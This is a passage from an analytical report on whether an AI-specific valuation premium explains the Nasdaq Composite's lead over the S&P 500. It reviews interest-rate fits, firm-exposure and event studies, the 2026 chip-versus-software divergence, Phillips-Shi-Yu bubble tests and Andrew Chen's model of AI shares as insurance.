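| 2022 | 3.9% | +2.4 | −17.0% | −19% |
| 2023 | 3.9% | 0.0 | +15.4% | +5% |
| 2024 | 4.6% | +0.7 | +4.3% | −2% |
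| 2025 | 4.2% | −0.4 | +3.4% | +9% |

The fit is much worse after 2022. The pattern implies a 12% rise in the ratio over the three years to the end of 2025, but the ratio rose 25%. In 2026 the direction was also wrong. The yield had climbed to 4.94% by 17 September, which implies a fall of about 4% in the ratio, but the ratio was up 4% when both indices set their records on 6 October.

Marketplace reported that higher rates that autumn mainly hurt shares outside technology. Lower interest rates therefore cannot have caused the 2026 highs, but this doesn't show that an AI premium did. The large technology companies now earn enormous profits, and the valuation of a sector that trades at 17 times forecast earnings no longer depends much on profits in the distant future. Rising earnings could lift such shares even as higher yields push them down.

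AI can also affect yields. If investors expect AI to speed up economic growth, or if companies borrow heavily to build data centres, yields should rise along with AI shares. Holding yields constant would then remove part of the AI effect that the test is meant to find.

### Comparing companies by the work their staff do

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, avoided having to list AI companies by looking at which companies employ people whose work ChatGPT could do. They used a language model to grade 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations by whether ChatGPT could help with them, and averaged the grades for each occupation. They then scored each listed US company according to its mix of jobs, which they took from millions of public online profiles. The average score, weighted by company size, was 44.5% in the most exposed fifth of companies and 26.1% in the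 least exposed fifth.

One study sorted companies by their exposure to AI the day before ChatGPT's release and followed them until 14 December 2022. Adjusted for market-wide movements, the most exposed fifth beat the least exposed by 0.44% a day, or almost 5% over the two weeks. Adjusting for five standard risk factors reduced this to 0.35% a day. Both results are highly statistically significant. There was no significant difference between the groups just before or after the two weeks, and the gain had not reversed three months later.

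This is good evidence against a purely technology-wide explanation, because industry explains only 31% of the differences in exposure. Comparing companies only with others in their own industry gave about the same result, as did leaving out the technology sector (0.38% a day). However, the technology sector was defined as information and professional services. Chip makers are classified as manufacturers, so leaving out the sector removes Microsoft but keeps Nvidia.

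On 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, the Federal Reserve's chairman at the time, Jerome Powell, signalled smaller interest rate rises in a speech, and the Composite rose 4.4%. Adjusting for the market removes the average effect of the speech, but not any extra effect on companies with many office workers if their shares are more sensitive to rates. The within-industry comparison reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

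The larger limitation for the Nasdaq question is that the study mainly measures which employers might save on labour, while the companies that dominate the Composite sell AI or the equipment behind it. To check that the two effects were separate, the researchers added four measures of whether a company's products benefit from AI. Three predicted higher returns in the same two weeks, which suggests that investors also bid up the shares of AI suppliers. With these measures included, the labour effect fell only slightly, from 1.7 to 1.4 percentage points for a typical difference in exposure.

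Those four measures correlate only modestly, so the list of companies with an AI premium depends on which measure one picks. One is a list that Goldman Sachs drew up in August 2023, after many of the shares on it had already risen sharply. For another, Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson measured the share of a company's workers with AI skills on their CVs, but for most companies that data ends in 2021. Chen notes that his paper, which was written by agents, fails to cite Babina and her co-authors. That may be one reason why it relies on an index instead of a measure of AI exposure.

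Babina and her co-authors also found that companies which invest more in AI have higher market betas, meaning that their shares tend to rise and fall more with the market. They attribute this to AI giving companies new options for growth. But if the market rises 20%, a share with a beta of 1.2 should rise about 24% without any news about AI. A comparison that ignores beta would count the extra four points as an AI effect.

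### Comparing companies by how their shares react to AI use

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured exposure to AI from share prices. They built a weekly index of growth in AI use from the records of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The index combines the amount of text processed, the money spent and the number of users.

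Each week for 108 weeks, from March 2024 to March 2026, they estimated how strongly each company's shares had moved with that index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the market. They sorted about 3,400 companies into five groups by the result and recorded the next week's returns. The most exposed group beat the least exposed by 0.60% a week, which would compound to about 37% a year.

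The next table shows versions of the test that check whether the apparent AI premium just reflects the broader technology boom. A t-statistic of about 2 or more conventionally means that a result is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Version of the test | Weekly return, most exposed minus least exposed | t-statistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main version, larger companies count for more | 0.60% | 2.85 |
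| Every company counts equally | 0.29% | 1.89 |
| Exposure measured after allowing for technology shares | 0.49% | 2.50 |
| Exposure measured after allowing for AI and robotics funds | 0.53% | 2.58 |
| Exposure measured after allowing for chip makers | 0.35% | 1.75 |
| As above, and returns adjusted for five risk factors and momentum | 0.26% | 1.29 |

The result holds after controlling for technology shares but is much weaker after controlling for chip shares, so the boom in chip shares probably explains a good part of it. This is not necessarily evidence against an AI premium, because demand for AI was also driving chip shares.

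Borri and his co-authors use "AI premium" to mean a difference in returns, whereas the AI premium in Chen's chart is a difference in valuations. Higher returns can even go with lower valuations. If investors find AI-exposed shares risky and demand a higher return for holding them, they will pay less for the same profits, and the multiple will be lower. If the returns came from investors growing steadily more optimistic about these companies, the multiples would have risen. Borri and his co-authors consider both explanations and do not settle on one.

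The figures show little sign of a valuation gap. The companies most exposed to AI had slightly more book value per dollar of share price than the least exposed, making them about 5% cheaper on that measure, but the difference could be due to chance.

This is also limited evidence, because an exposure estimated from 13 weekly returns is very noisy and the groups change every week. Shares in both extreme groups have weekly swings about twice as large as those in the middle group, as one would expect if chance decided many of the placements. Retail was the industry with the highest exposure, so the measure captures something other than the companies most people would call AI shares.

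### Model releases and the DeepSeek shock

An event study compares companies over a few days around an announcement, assuming that nothing else important happens to them in that time. Borri and his co-authors found that the companies most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over the five days around major model releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. After adjustment for risk factors, the difference was 0.9%, which was borderline statistically significant. Reactions to releases by other developers were weaker.

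An event return measures the change in a share's value but not the size of its AI premium. Suppose AI has already raised one share 20% above its price without AI and has not raised another at all. A new model comes out and both shares rise 5%. The event study measures the same effect for both, but the premium is now 26% for the first share and 5% for the second. Calculating the size of the premium would require adding up every change since a date when it was zero, and nobody knows that date.

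Adding up event returns would also miss whatever investors had already expected. Eisfeldt and her co-authors could not repeat their study for GPT-4 in March 2023, because investors knew the model was coming. The companies with the most exposed workforces had already gained in the days before its release. Borri and his co-authors left out the weeks with major releases and still found a weekly difference in returns of 0.34%, so more than half of the effect built up outside those weeks.

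The largest shock so far hit the suppliers of AI. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones and that the company appeared to have built for much less money. On 27 January Nvidia and Broadcom each fell 17%. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. But Apple rose 3% that day, Salesforce rose 4%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average gained 0.7%.

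A general loss of enthusiasm for technology does not easily explain that split. Investors seem to have concluded that cheaper AI would mean fewer chip sales and lower costs for companies that use AI. The split barely showed in the indices, where the Composite fell 3.1% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, so the ratio of the two moved by only 1.6%.

The episode has serious problems as a measure of the AI premium, though. Markets reacted a week after the release, so a five-day window centred on the release date would have missed the fall, and one starting on the next trading day would have caught it only on its last day. Nvidia's shares were at a new record by the end of June 2025, and the event alone is not enough to tell whether the January fall was an overreaction or later good news offset it. Averaging DeepSeek's releases with OpenAI's also mixes news that hurts chip makers with news that helps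 them.

### Chip makers and software companies in 2026

Lower interest rates or general enthusiasm for technology shares should lift chip makers and software companies together. In 2026 the two groups moved apart twice, in opposite directions.

The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reported that by late February software shares were a third below their peak of the previous year, while the S&P 500 was close to its record. Software shares fell because investors feared that AI would ruin the companies' business models. According to Emily Herbert's article for the *Financial Times* (2026), the selling sped up after Anthropic launched tools for legal, sales and marketing work. Hedge funds meanwhile bet on chip makers and against software.

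Investors did not distinguish much between software companies at that stage. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* attributed most of the losses up to the end of February to an effect common to the whole software industry, and the rest to effects specific to individual companies.

The trade reversed after chip shares peaked on 22 June. Between then and late August, an equal-weighted software fund rose about 24% and a chip fund fell about 24%, the widest gap since at least 2011, according to CFi.CN's *软件股创纪录碾压芯片 资金4万亿大转移* (2026). The software group gained about $1.5 trillion in value, with 37 of its 45 shares rising, while the chip group lost about $2.6 trillion, with 59 of its 60 shares falling. In early July, chip shares lost 12% in two days while the Dow set a record (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*).

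In logarithms, software shares gained 0.22 that summer and chip shares lost 0.27. If AI news affects the two groups equally and in opposite directions, their shared movement is the average of these, about −0.03, and the AI effect is about 0.24 each way, so nearly all of the movement was the two groups diverging. The assumption of equal and opposite effects is only a guess, but the shared movement would have to be very different from −0.03 before a technology-wide cause could explain a gap of almost 50 percentage points.

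The autumn sell-off also fell mainly on chips. Chip shares lost more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had done so two months in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). Software kept its summer gains. On 4 December, a day after closing above 10,000, the main index of chip shares dropped another 6.4% (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

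By the second half of the year investors were also choosing between software companies. In late November the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike were up 89% and 72% for the year, while Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30% and Intuit 58%. Strategists told the Financial Times that investors were favoring companies with private data and loyal customers that AI can't easily replace.

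All of this is stronger evidence that investors price AI separately from technology than that AI shares carry a lasting premium. By late November the S&P 500's chip and software groups were both slightly down for the year, with software down less, so the wide gap in favour of chips had opened and closed within months. Max Uleer, head of multi-asset strategy at Deutsche Bank, told the paper that investors now view chip makers just as they viewed software six to nine months earlier.

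Some of the movement also had little to do with how investors valued AI. Hedge funds that had made the same bet had to unwind it at the same time. Chip shares fell again in November, when Democrats swept the midterm elections and investors feared a political backlash against data centres. Without earnings forecasts for each group, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from a change in multiples.

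### The case for a distinct AI premium

The best evidence for a distinct AI effect is the divergence of summer 2026, when one half of technology shares rose 24% and the other half fell 24%. A cause that acts on technology as a whole cannot produce that split. The ChatGPT study supports a distinct effect with a cleaner design, comparing companies within an industry over two weeks. After the DeepSeek news, which was bad for AI's suppliers, investors marked down those suppliers while buying other technology shares. Interest rates are the main rival explanation, but in 2026 they moved in the opposite direction from the one it requires.

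These findings show that AI changes the value of some companies relative to others. Chen's argument also requires investors to pay more for AI companies on average. AI raised the value of chip makers and lowered that of software companies in early 2026, then did the reverse that summer. The S&P 500's technology sector contains both groups, and in November it traded at a slightly lower multiple of forecast earnings than the other sectors. If some of its members carried an AI premium, a discount on others or doubt about the forecasts offset it.

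### The case for one long technology revaluation

Generative AI cannot have produced the Composite's lead of 2020, which was as large as its lead of 2025. Many of the same companies led in both years. Up to 2022 the lead moved with bond yields, roughly in line with the theory. Investors justified high prices for Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet first with cloud computing, then with the shift to remote work, and then with AI. On this view AI is only the latest reason to pay high prices for a few very profitable companies, and without it investors might have found another. The lack of a clear valuation gap in the Borri data also fits this view.

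The general revaluation account has trouble after 2022, when yields stopped explaining the ratio. It needs another force that raised the value of technology shares in general but still let chip makers and software companies diverge in 2026. The leads in 2020 and 2025 were the same size but may have had different causes. Low interest rates could have produced the first lead, rising rates could have removed much of it, and growing AI profits could then have produced the second. This combined explanation fits the evidence better than either a general revaluation or an AI premium alone. It also leaves less room for an AI premium, because profits would explain much of the later lead.

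## What do bubble tests find in the Nasdaq's record?

Economists can also test for bubbles in share prices without earnings data or a list of AI companies. They check whether a price rose at an accelerating rate, as it would if people bought mainly because they expected to sell for more later. If the acceleration is too strong for a random walk to explain, they call the period an explosive episode.

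Bubble tests on the Nasdaq give conflicting results for the AI years. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, found a bubble in the index between December 2022 and January 2025. Haiqiang Chen and colleagues found no explosive episode after March 2000. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, found no bubble in the index between 2020 and 2026. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the shortest stretch of prices each test could examine. Resolving it would still reveal little about an AI premium, because shares can trade at a high multiple for years without their prices accelerating.

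### How the Phillips-Shi-Yu test works

The most widely used test comes from Phillips, Shi and Yu's *Testing for multiple bubbles* (2015). Central banks use it too. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, for example, applies it to house prices in many countries. It starts with a regression:

Δy(t) = α + β y(t−1) + γ₁ Δy(t−1) + … + γ_K Δy(t−K) + u(t)

Here y(t) is usually the logarithm of a price or of a price-dividend ratio in month t, Δy(t) is its change since the month before, and u(t) is a random error. The lagged changes absorb short-run momentum. The test is about β:

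- If β is zero, the next change does not depend on the level, and the price follows a random walk.
- If β is negative, the price tends to return to an average.
- If β is positive, the price moves away faster the further it has already gone.

Suppose α is zero, β is 0.05, and y measures how far the price has risen since the start of the period. When y is 0.20, the regression predicts a rise of 0.01 next month, or about 1%. When y is 0.40, it predicts about 2%. Steady growth doesn't count as explosive, however fast it is. If a price rises by 2% every month, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so α captures the growth and β stays at zero.

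The augmented Dickey-Fuller statistic is the estimate of β divided by its standard error. Economists normally look for large negative values, which are evidence that a series returns to its average. Phillips, Shi and Yu look for large positive values, at the right-hand end of the distribution, so their test is called "right-tailed".

An earlier version of the test started every regression at the first observation. That works for a single bubble, but in a long sample an old boom and crash can keep the test from detecting a newer one. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013) therefore lets both ends of the window move, and compares the two versions on the S&P 500's price-dividend ratio from 1871 to 2010. The older version found only two episodes and missed the crisis of 2007 to 2008. The newer one found that crisis, the crash of 1929, the boom of 1954, October 1987 and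 the dot-com bubble. It also picked out the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974, because β is positive during an accelerating fall too.

For each month, the researcher runs the regression on every window that ends in that month and meets a minimum length, then keeps the largest statistic. The largest of these monthly figures is the overall test statistic. A sample of 611 months with a minimum window of 50 months has about 158,000 windows.

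Some windows will look explosive by chance, so the researcher simulates thousands of random walks of the same length as the sample and records the largest statistic from each. The 5% threshold is the value that 95% of these maximums stay below. For the 611-month sample it is 2.239, compared with about −0.1 for a single window.

The researcher dates an episode by comparing each month's figure with a threshold simulated for that month. The episode starts when the figure first rises above the threshold and ends when it falls back below.

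A rejection shows that prices accelerated but not why. Phillips and colleagues point out that a changing discount rate can make prices temporarily explosive without a bubble, and they recommend the test as a warning signal.

### What the three studies found in the index

Chen and colleagues tested monthly, inflation-adjusted prices of the Nasdaq Composite from 1975 to 2025 for bubbles. Their overall statistic was 2.199, above the 10% threshold of 1.996 but below the 5% threshold of 2.239. The only bubble episode they identified ran from November 1999 to March 2000.

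The same test on data ending in 2005 also gave a statistic of exactly 2.199, because the largest value in both samples came from the same dot-com window. That exceeded the shorter sample's 5% threshold of 2.175, but twenty more years of data added more windows and raised the threshold. The overall statistic therefore provides no information about AI. The relevant evidence is the monthly figures for 2020 to 2025, none of which crossed the threshold.

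Sarkar and Wells changed the test to allow for changing volatility. The usual thresholds come from random walks whose typical step size never changes. If prices begin to swing more widely, an ordinary random run can be large enough to look like an acceleration. Their version uses daily prices, fixes the start of the window and allows only one episode per series. An episode begins when the statistic rises above a level that a random walk stays below nine times in ten, and remains there for two months. It ends when the statistic drops below a level that a real bubble would exceed nine times in ten.

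They found no episode in the Nasdaq from 2020 to 2026. Using data from 1982 to 2012, they dated the dot-com bubble's explosive phase from April 1995 to September 2000. Another group of researchers found that this phase lasted five months, which suggests that the dates from such tests are rough even in the best-known case.

Basele, Phillips and Shi applied the Phillips-Shi-Yu test to data from January 2017 to January 2025 and found bubbles at some point in the Nasdaq and in all of the Magnificent Seven. From December 2022 on, they found bubbles in the index and in every one of the seven except Apple. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), again reports clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia, and warns that index fund investors may be less diversified than they assume.

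The estimated acceleration was mostly slight, though. For 2017 to 2021, Basele and colleagues could clearly distinguish only Nvidia and Tesla from near-random-walk behaviour. Sarkar and Wells calculated 95% confidence intervals for 2022 to 2026 in a set of twelve shares, and only Micron's lay entirely in the explosive range.

### Why the index results differ

All of these index results use prices alone, before any adjustment for technology, so the difference must come from the data or the version of the test.

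The start of the sample matters because it determines the shortest window. Phillips, Shi and Yu recommend a minimum of 0.01 + 1.8/√T as a fraction of the sample, where T is the number of observations. The rule gives very different results for the samples in question:

| Data | Observations | Shortest window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly, 1975 to 2025 | 611 | 50 months |
| Monthly, 1975 to 2005 | 372 | 38 months |
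| Monthly, January 2017 to January 2025 | 97 | about 19 months |
| Daily, January 2017 to January 2025 | about 2,030 | about 5 months |

Each window must be at least 50 months long, so one that starts in January 2023 can't end before February 2027. The shortest window ending in December 2025 starts in November 2021, near the peak before the 2022 fall. Every regression that Chen and colleagues ran on the whole AI rally therefore also included that fall. A fall followed by a recovery looks more like a price returning to its average than one accelerating away from it. In the index test by Sarkar and Wells, the windows that cover the rally also include the fall, since all of them start in 2020.

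A test on data from 2017 onward could use windows that start after the 2022 low. That would make explosive growth easier to find, but only over short periods, because the rally as a whole slowed from 2023 to 2025. A window of five or even nineteen months could still catch a burst of explosive growth within the rally. Whether to call such a burst a "bubble" is partly the same question as whether to measure the Nasdaq's lead from the end of 2022.

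Assuming constant volatility is also riskier with daily data than with monthly data. Monthly prices smooth out large swings that last a few days, while daily prices include both those swings and the calm stretches between them. Sarkar and Wells give the example of Nvidia from June to November 2023, when its price was unusually volatile. The older constant-volatility test dates a bubble to those months, but their test does not.

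### The same shares under different tests

Basele and colleagues controlled for market and industry movements only when they tested individual shares, so the controls can't explain the disagreement about the index. They may explain some of the disagreement about companies. If Amazon's price accelerates gently while the whole market swings up and down, removing the market's swings makes the acceleration easier to detect. But if Amazon accelerates only because every technology share does, removing the industry's movement makes the acceleration disappear.

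The table compares results for the Magnificent Seven. The first column shows the test with controls, from December 2022 to January 2025. The middle columns show tests by Chen and colleagues on each company's history (from 1990 at the earliest), before and after adjusting for its revenue and research spending. The last column shows the test by Sarkar and Wells for 2022 to 2026.

| Share | With market and industry controls | Long history, no controls | Long history, after adjustment | Changing volatility |
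| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Explosive | Explosive | No | Explosive |
| Alphabet | Explosive | Explosive (10% level only) | No | Explosive |
| Microsoft | Explosive | Explosive | No | No |
| Tesla | Explosive | Explosive | Explosive | No |
| Amazon | Explosive | No | No | No |
| Meta | Explosive | No | No | No |
| Apple | No | No | Explosive | No |

The entries for Tesla and Apple in the middle columns mainly reflect earlier episodes, not the AI rally. Tesla's main episode was in 2020 and 2021, when Sarkar and Wells also found one, and Apple's was in the early to mid-2000s. Nvidia is the strongest case for an episode in the AI years, since three versions of the test found one, but the dates differ. Chen and colleagues found Nvidia explosive from January 2024 to the end of their data in March 2026, while Sarkar and Wells put the end of the episode in August or September 2024.

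Sarkar and Wells also tested five other AI companies, bringing the total to twelve. After 2022, their method flagged six of the twelve, and the older constant-volatility test flagged eleven. They judge eleven to be implausibly many, but nobody knows how many of the shares were really in a bubble.

Three bubble episodes were listed as still under way in May 2026: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company's since September 2025, and Alphabet's and Micron's since October. The summer slump in chip shares began six weeks later. A slump would be expected after a bubble, but lower profit expectations could also have caused it.

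### Can technology adoption alone set off the test?

Chen and colleagues argue that it can. In their model, the extra dividend growth from a new technology, δ(t), climbs to a peak as companies adopt the technology and then fades. Investors see this coming, so by the Campbell-Shiller formula the logarithm of the price-dividend ratio equals a constant plus

T(t) = δ(t+1) + ρ δ(t+2) + ρ² δ(t+3) + …

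where ρ is slightly below 1. Before the extra dividends begin, each passing year brings all of them one year closer, so T(t) grows by a factor of 1/ρ a year. A rational bubble grows at exactly the same rate. During that phase, no test that uses only the price-dividend ratio can tell the two apart. The ratio later falls back as the technology matures, and the whole path resembles a bubble and a crash.

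They then simulated 200 price histories for each setting, all containing a technology but no bubble. Each history had 300 periods, and the technology affected growth in 120 of them. At a 5% threshold, the test should give a false alarm in about 5% of histories. The table also includes a calculation of how much the technology raises dividends in total.

| Peak extra dividend growth per period | Total rise in dividends from the technology | False alarms, prices with trend removed | False alarms, price-dividend ratio |
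| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 4.5% | 2% |
| 2 points | 3.3-fold | 6% | 3% |
| 4 points | 11-fold | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 8 points | 120-fold | 34% | 64% |
| 15 points | 8,100-fold | 93.5% | 100% |

The bottom row gives the headline result, false alarms in 93% to 100% of simulations. In that row, the technology multiplies dividends by about 8,100, which no technology has done for a stock market. Chen and colleagues seem to have mixed their units. They justify the 15 points with the yearly earnings growth of the Magnificent Seven, but apply it in each of 120 periods. If the periods are years, the boom lasts more than a century. If they are months, it lasts a plausible ten years, but the growth is about twelve times too fast.

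A peak of 15 points a year is 1.25 points a month, and over ten years it would roughly double dividends. With the random noise also scaled to months, the size of the technology's effect relative to the noise is close to that in the 4-point row, where about one history in ten gave a false alarm. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that a realistic boom makes false alarms perhaps twice as common as they should be, though still far from certain.

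False alarms are more common when investors are uncertain about the technology. In a version of the model where investors learn gradually how much the technology will bring, the false alarm rate for the price-dividend ratio rose from 10.4% to as much as 29%.

### Removing the technology from prices

Chen and colleagues propose to estimate the part of the price that technology explains, subtract it and test the remainder. For the AI years they did this in four steps:

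1. They took monthly data from 2006 to 2019, a period they assume was free of bubbles.
2. They regressed the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq Composite on three measures of technology: business investment in IT, patent grants, and total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that produce it).
3. They used the result to predict the index from 2020 to 2025.
4. They ran the Phillips-Shi-Yu test on the gap between the actual and the predicted price.

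The gap averaged −0.19 in logarithms, so the index was on average about 17% below the level that the technology measures predicted. The index was furthest above the prediction in July 2023, by about 4%. The test statistic was −0.275, far below the 10% threshold of 1.81, so the test did not reject the hypothesis of no bubble. The result was the same when any one of the three measures was left out, and for 121 other choices of training period. One version with nine explanatory variables did reject the hypothesis at the 10% level, which the paper attributes to noise from the additional variables.

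This is weaker evidence against an AI bubble than it looks. The ordinary test had found no bubble signal in the index after 2000, so the adjustment had none to remove in the AI years. It changed the results only for individual companies, removing the signals for Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

The method also barely detects the dot-com bubble. With a training period of 1975 to 1990, the adjusted statistic for that episode was 1.952, against a 10% threshold of 1.918, and the test dated the bubble from December 1999 to March 2000. The statistic fell below the threshold when the training period ended in 1988 or 1992, or when the technology data came from three or six months earlier. Since the test can miss the dot-com bubble, its failure to find one in the 2020s is weak evidence that there was none.

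In one simulated history with a bubble between periods 100 and 200, the ordinary test gave a false alarm at period 59. The adjusted test avoided the false alarm but did not detect the bubble until period 184, which would have given a regulator relying on it little time before the collapse.

### When the boom raises the technology measures

The larger problem is that a boom can itself raise the measures. High share prices make it cheap for companies to raise money, which they may spend on data centres, software and research. This spending counts as IT investment, so the regression predicts a higher Nasdaq and part of the bubble appears justified by technology.

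In Chen and colleagues' formula, if the technology measures absorb a share *s* of a bubble, the adjusted price contains only (1 − *s*) of it. If a bubble raises log prices by 0.30 and the measures absorb 60% of that, the test has only 0.12 to detect. A rejection of the no-bubble hypothesis is therefore believable despite this feedback, but a failure to reject may only mean that the measures absorbed the bubble.

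The size of the regression's coefficients makes this a serious concern. In the 2006 to 2019 data, a 1% rise in IT investment goes with a rise of about 2.1% in the Nasdaq. In the 1975 to 1990 data, the figure is less than 0.5%. If AI spending raised IT investment by 30% and nothing else changed, the predicted index would rise by 75% under the newer estimate and by 13% under the older one. A formal test also rejected the assumption that the coefficients stay constant within each period.

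Chen and colleagues checked whether Nasdaq returns help to predict the technology measures, and found no evidence that they did from 2023 to 2025. But that is at most 35 months of data, and a data centre can take years to plan and build. They accept that their result limits how much unexplained acceleration there could have been, but doesn't prove that speculation was absent.

### Explosive prices and valuation gaps

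Even a perfect test of this kind would not measure a valuation gap. If AI shares trade at 30 times earnings and other shares at 20 for five years, while earnings in both groups grow by 10% a year, prices in both groups also grow by 10% a year. β is then zero for both, so the test finds no bubble despite a constant 50% premium.

The test can also miss a widening gap. If the multiple on AI shares rises from 20 to 30 at an even pace over five years, it adds about 8.4% a year to their price growth. Their prices grow faster than other shares', but at a constant rate, so the growth is not explosive.

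A company's share price can also accelerate with no change in valuation, if its profits accelerate and its multiple stays the same. Profit growth may partly explain Nvidia's episode, since Sarkar and Wells found that it began after an unexpectedly strong earnings report in November 2023 and ended after the August 2024 report. Their test uses only the share price, so it cannot separate the growth in Nvidia's profits from any change in its multiple.

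The valuation gap can be wide even when bubble tests find no explosive episode. In October 2025, technology shares in the S&P 500 traded at a premium of 60% or more over other sectors on forecast earnings, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Sarkar and Wells found an explosive episode in the Nasdaq that month.

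## Does the record fit a model in which investors buy AI shares as insurance?

Bubble tests don't explain why investors would pay more for AI shares. Andrew Chen proposes that people who fear losing income to AI buy AI shares to offset the loss. His model predicts that these shares trade at 1.3 to 2 times the price-dividend ratio of other shares.

The record fits this model poorly. Technology shares were inside that range in autumn 2025, but by November 2026 their premium on forecast earnings had disappeared. The paper cites the Nasdaq Composite's lead of about 50%, which is a price ratio. The model could not produce a lead that large between two indices that share so many companies.

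### How the model works

The model has two groups. Ordinary investors, whom Chen treats as one household, trade listed shares and set their prices. AI owners hold stakes in private AI companies, in which the household cannot invest.

In a normal year, total consumption and all dividends grow by 2%. Each year there is also a small probability *p* of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. In the paper's main example, it has these effects:

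- Total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves. The household therefore consumes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it did before, a fall of 25%.
- Listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Their dividends grow by a factor of 1.5 × 32/15 = 3.2.
- The share of other companies falls from 85% to 68%, so their dividends grow by a factor of only 1.5 × 68/85 = 1.2.

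In this model, AI shares act as insurance because they pay most when the household is poorest. The insurance is only partial, because the household loses mainly labour income and can't invest in the private companies that gain.

A singularity may also cause human extinction, with probability ξ, which would make all shares worthless. A higher ξ therefore lowers the premium on AI shares.

### The formula at a probability of 1%

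The price-dividend ratio of either group of shares is

P/D = A / (1 − A), where A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × M × Γ]

β = 0.96 measures the household's patience, γ = 4 is its aversion to risk and g = 0.02 is normal growth. Γ is the factor by which a singularity multiplies dividends, 3.2 for AI shares and 1.2 for the others. M is the factor by which a singularity raises the value of an extra dollar to the household. With consumption at 0.75 of its old level, M = 0.75^(−4) = 3.16.

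Take p = 1% and no extinction risk. The term in front of the bracket is 0.96/1.02³ = 0.9046.

| | Non-AI shares | AI shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bracket | 0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2 = 1.028 | 0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 3.2 = 1.091 |
| A | 0.9299 | 0.9871 |
| P/D from the formula | 13.3 | about 76 |
| P/D in Chen's table | 13.3 | 26.5 |

The formula's result is exact for non-AI shares but far too high for AI shares, because it assumes that every singularity multiplies AI dividends by 3.2. The first can, because AI companies start with only 15% of dividends. A second would raise their share from 32% to 46% and multiply their dividends by only 2.1. If the factor stayed at 3.2, AI companies would receive about 146% of all dividends after three singularities.

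The error is large because A is close to 1. When A is 0.987, the denominator is 0.013, and cutting A by 0.01 would lower the ratio from 76 to 43.

Chen's table avoids the problem by working backwards from a distant state in which AI companies receive nearly all dividends and their multiple is about 15. The multiple is 17.6 when their share of dividends is 46%, 19.5 when it is 32%, and 26.5 when it is 15%, the share assumed for today.

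The same result follows without the recursion. AI and non-AI shares together receive all dividends, which a singularity always multiplies by 1.5, so the formula is exact for the whole market and gives a price-dividend ratio of 15.25. Non-AI shares receive 85% of dividends and have a ratio of 13.26. AI shares receive the other 15%, so their ratio is (15.25 − 0.85 × 13.26) / 0.15 = 26.5.

### The predicted premium

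The next table compares the formula with Chen's exact figures. All columns except the last assume no extinction risk.

| Yearly probability of a singularity | AI shares, formula | AI shares, exact | Non-AI shares | AI / non-AI, exact | AI / non-AI with 20% extinction risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10.5 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | 11.7 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 17.5 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
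| 0.8% | 33.0 | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1.0% | 76.4 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The prediction of 1.3 to 2 corresponds to the rows from 0.5% to 1%. With no chance of a singularity, both groups would trade at 9.5 times dividends. Non-AI shares also become more expensive as the probability rises, because their dividends grow by 20% in a year when the household's consumption falls.

Most of the premium depends on the household being unable to buy stakes in private AI companies. If it could buy them and keep its full share of consumption, AI shares would trade at 9.1 times dividends and the others at 8.8, a premium of only 4%.

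### Comparing the model with the Nasdaq's lead

Chen calls the Nasdaq's lead of about 50% "consistent with rising relative valuations for AI-exposed stocks", but gives three reasons for caution: the Nasdaq is broader than AI shares, its lead partly reflects earnings growth, and the S&P 500 also holds many AI companies. All three are serious problems for the comparison.

The lead of 1.5 falls in the middle of the predicted range only by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The model predicts the ratio of one group's valuation multiple to another's on a given day, while the 1.5 is how much one index has risen relative to another since January 2015. Had the chart started at the end of 2020, it would have ended 2025 at 0.99, and the same comparison would have shown no premium.

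The model fits less well once the overlap between the indices is taken into account. Suppose AI shares make up 60% of the Composite's value and 40% of the S&P 500's, as in the earlier example. At p = 1%, the model's multiples of 26.5 for AI shares and 13.3 for other shares give the Composite a price-dividend ratio of 19.0 and the S&P 500 one of 16.6. The gap is 14%, and at p = 0.5% it is 7%. Even if AI shares had an infinite multiple, the gap would only reach 50%. So if the model is right, most of the Composite's lead must come from something other than demand for insurance.

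In the model, AI companies' dividends grow at the same 2% as other companies' until a singularity happens, so AI shares can pull ahead only if investors raise their estimate of *p*. In reality, faster earnings growth accounts for AI shares' whole lead when measured on forecast earnings.

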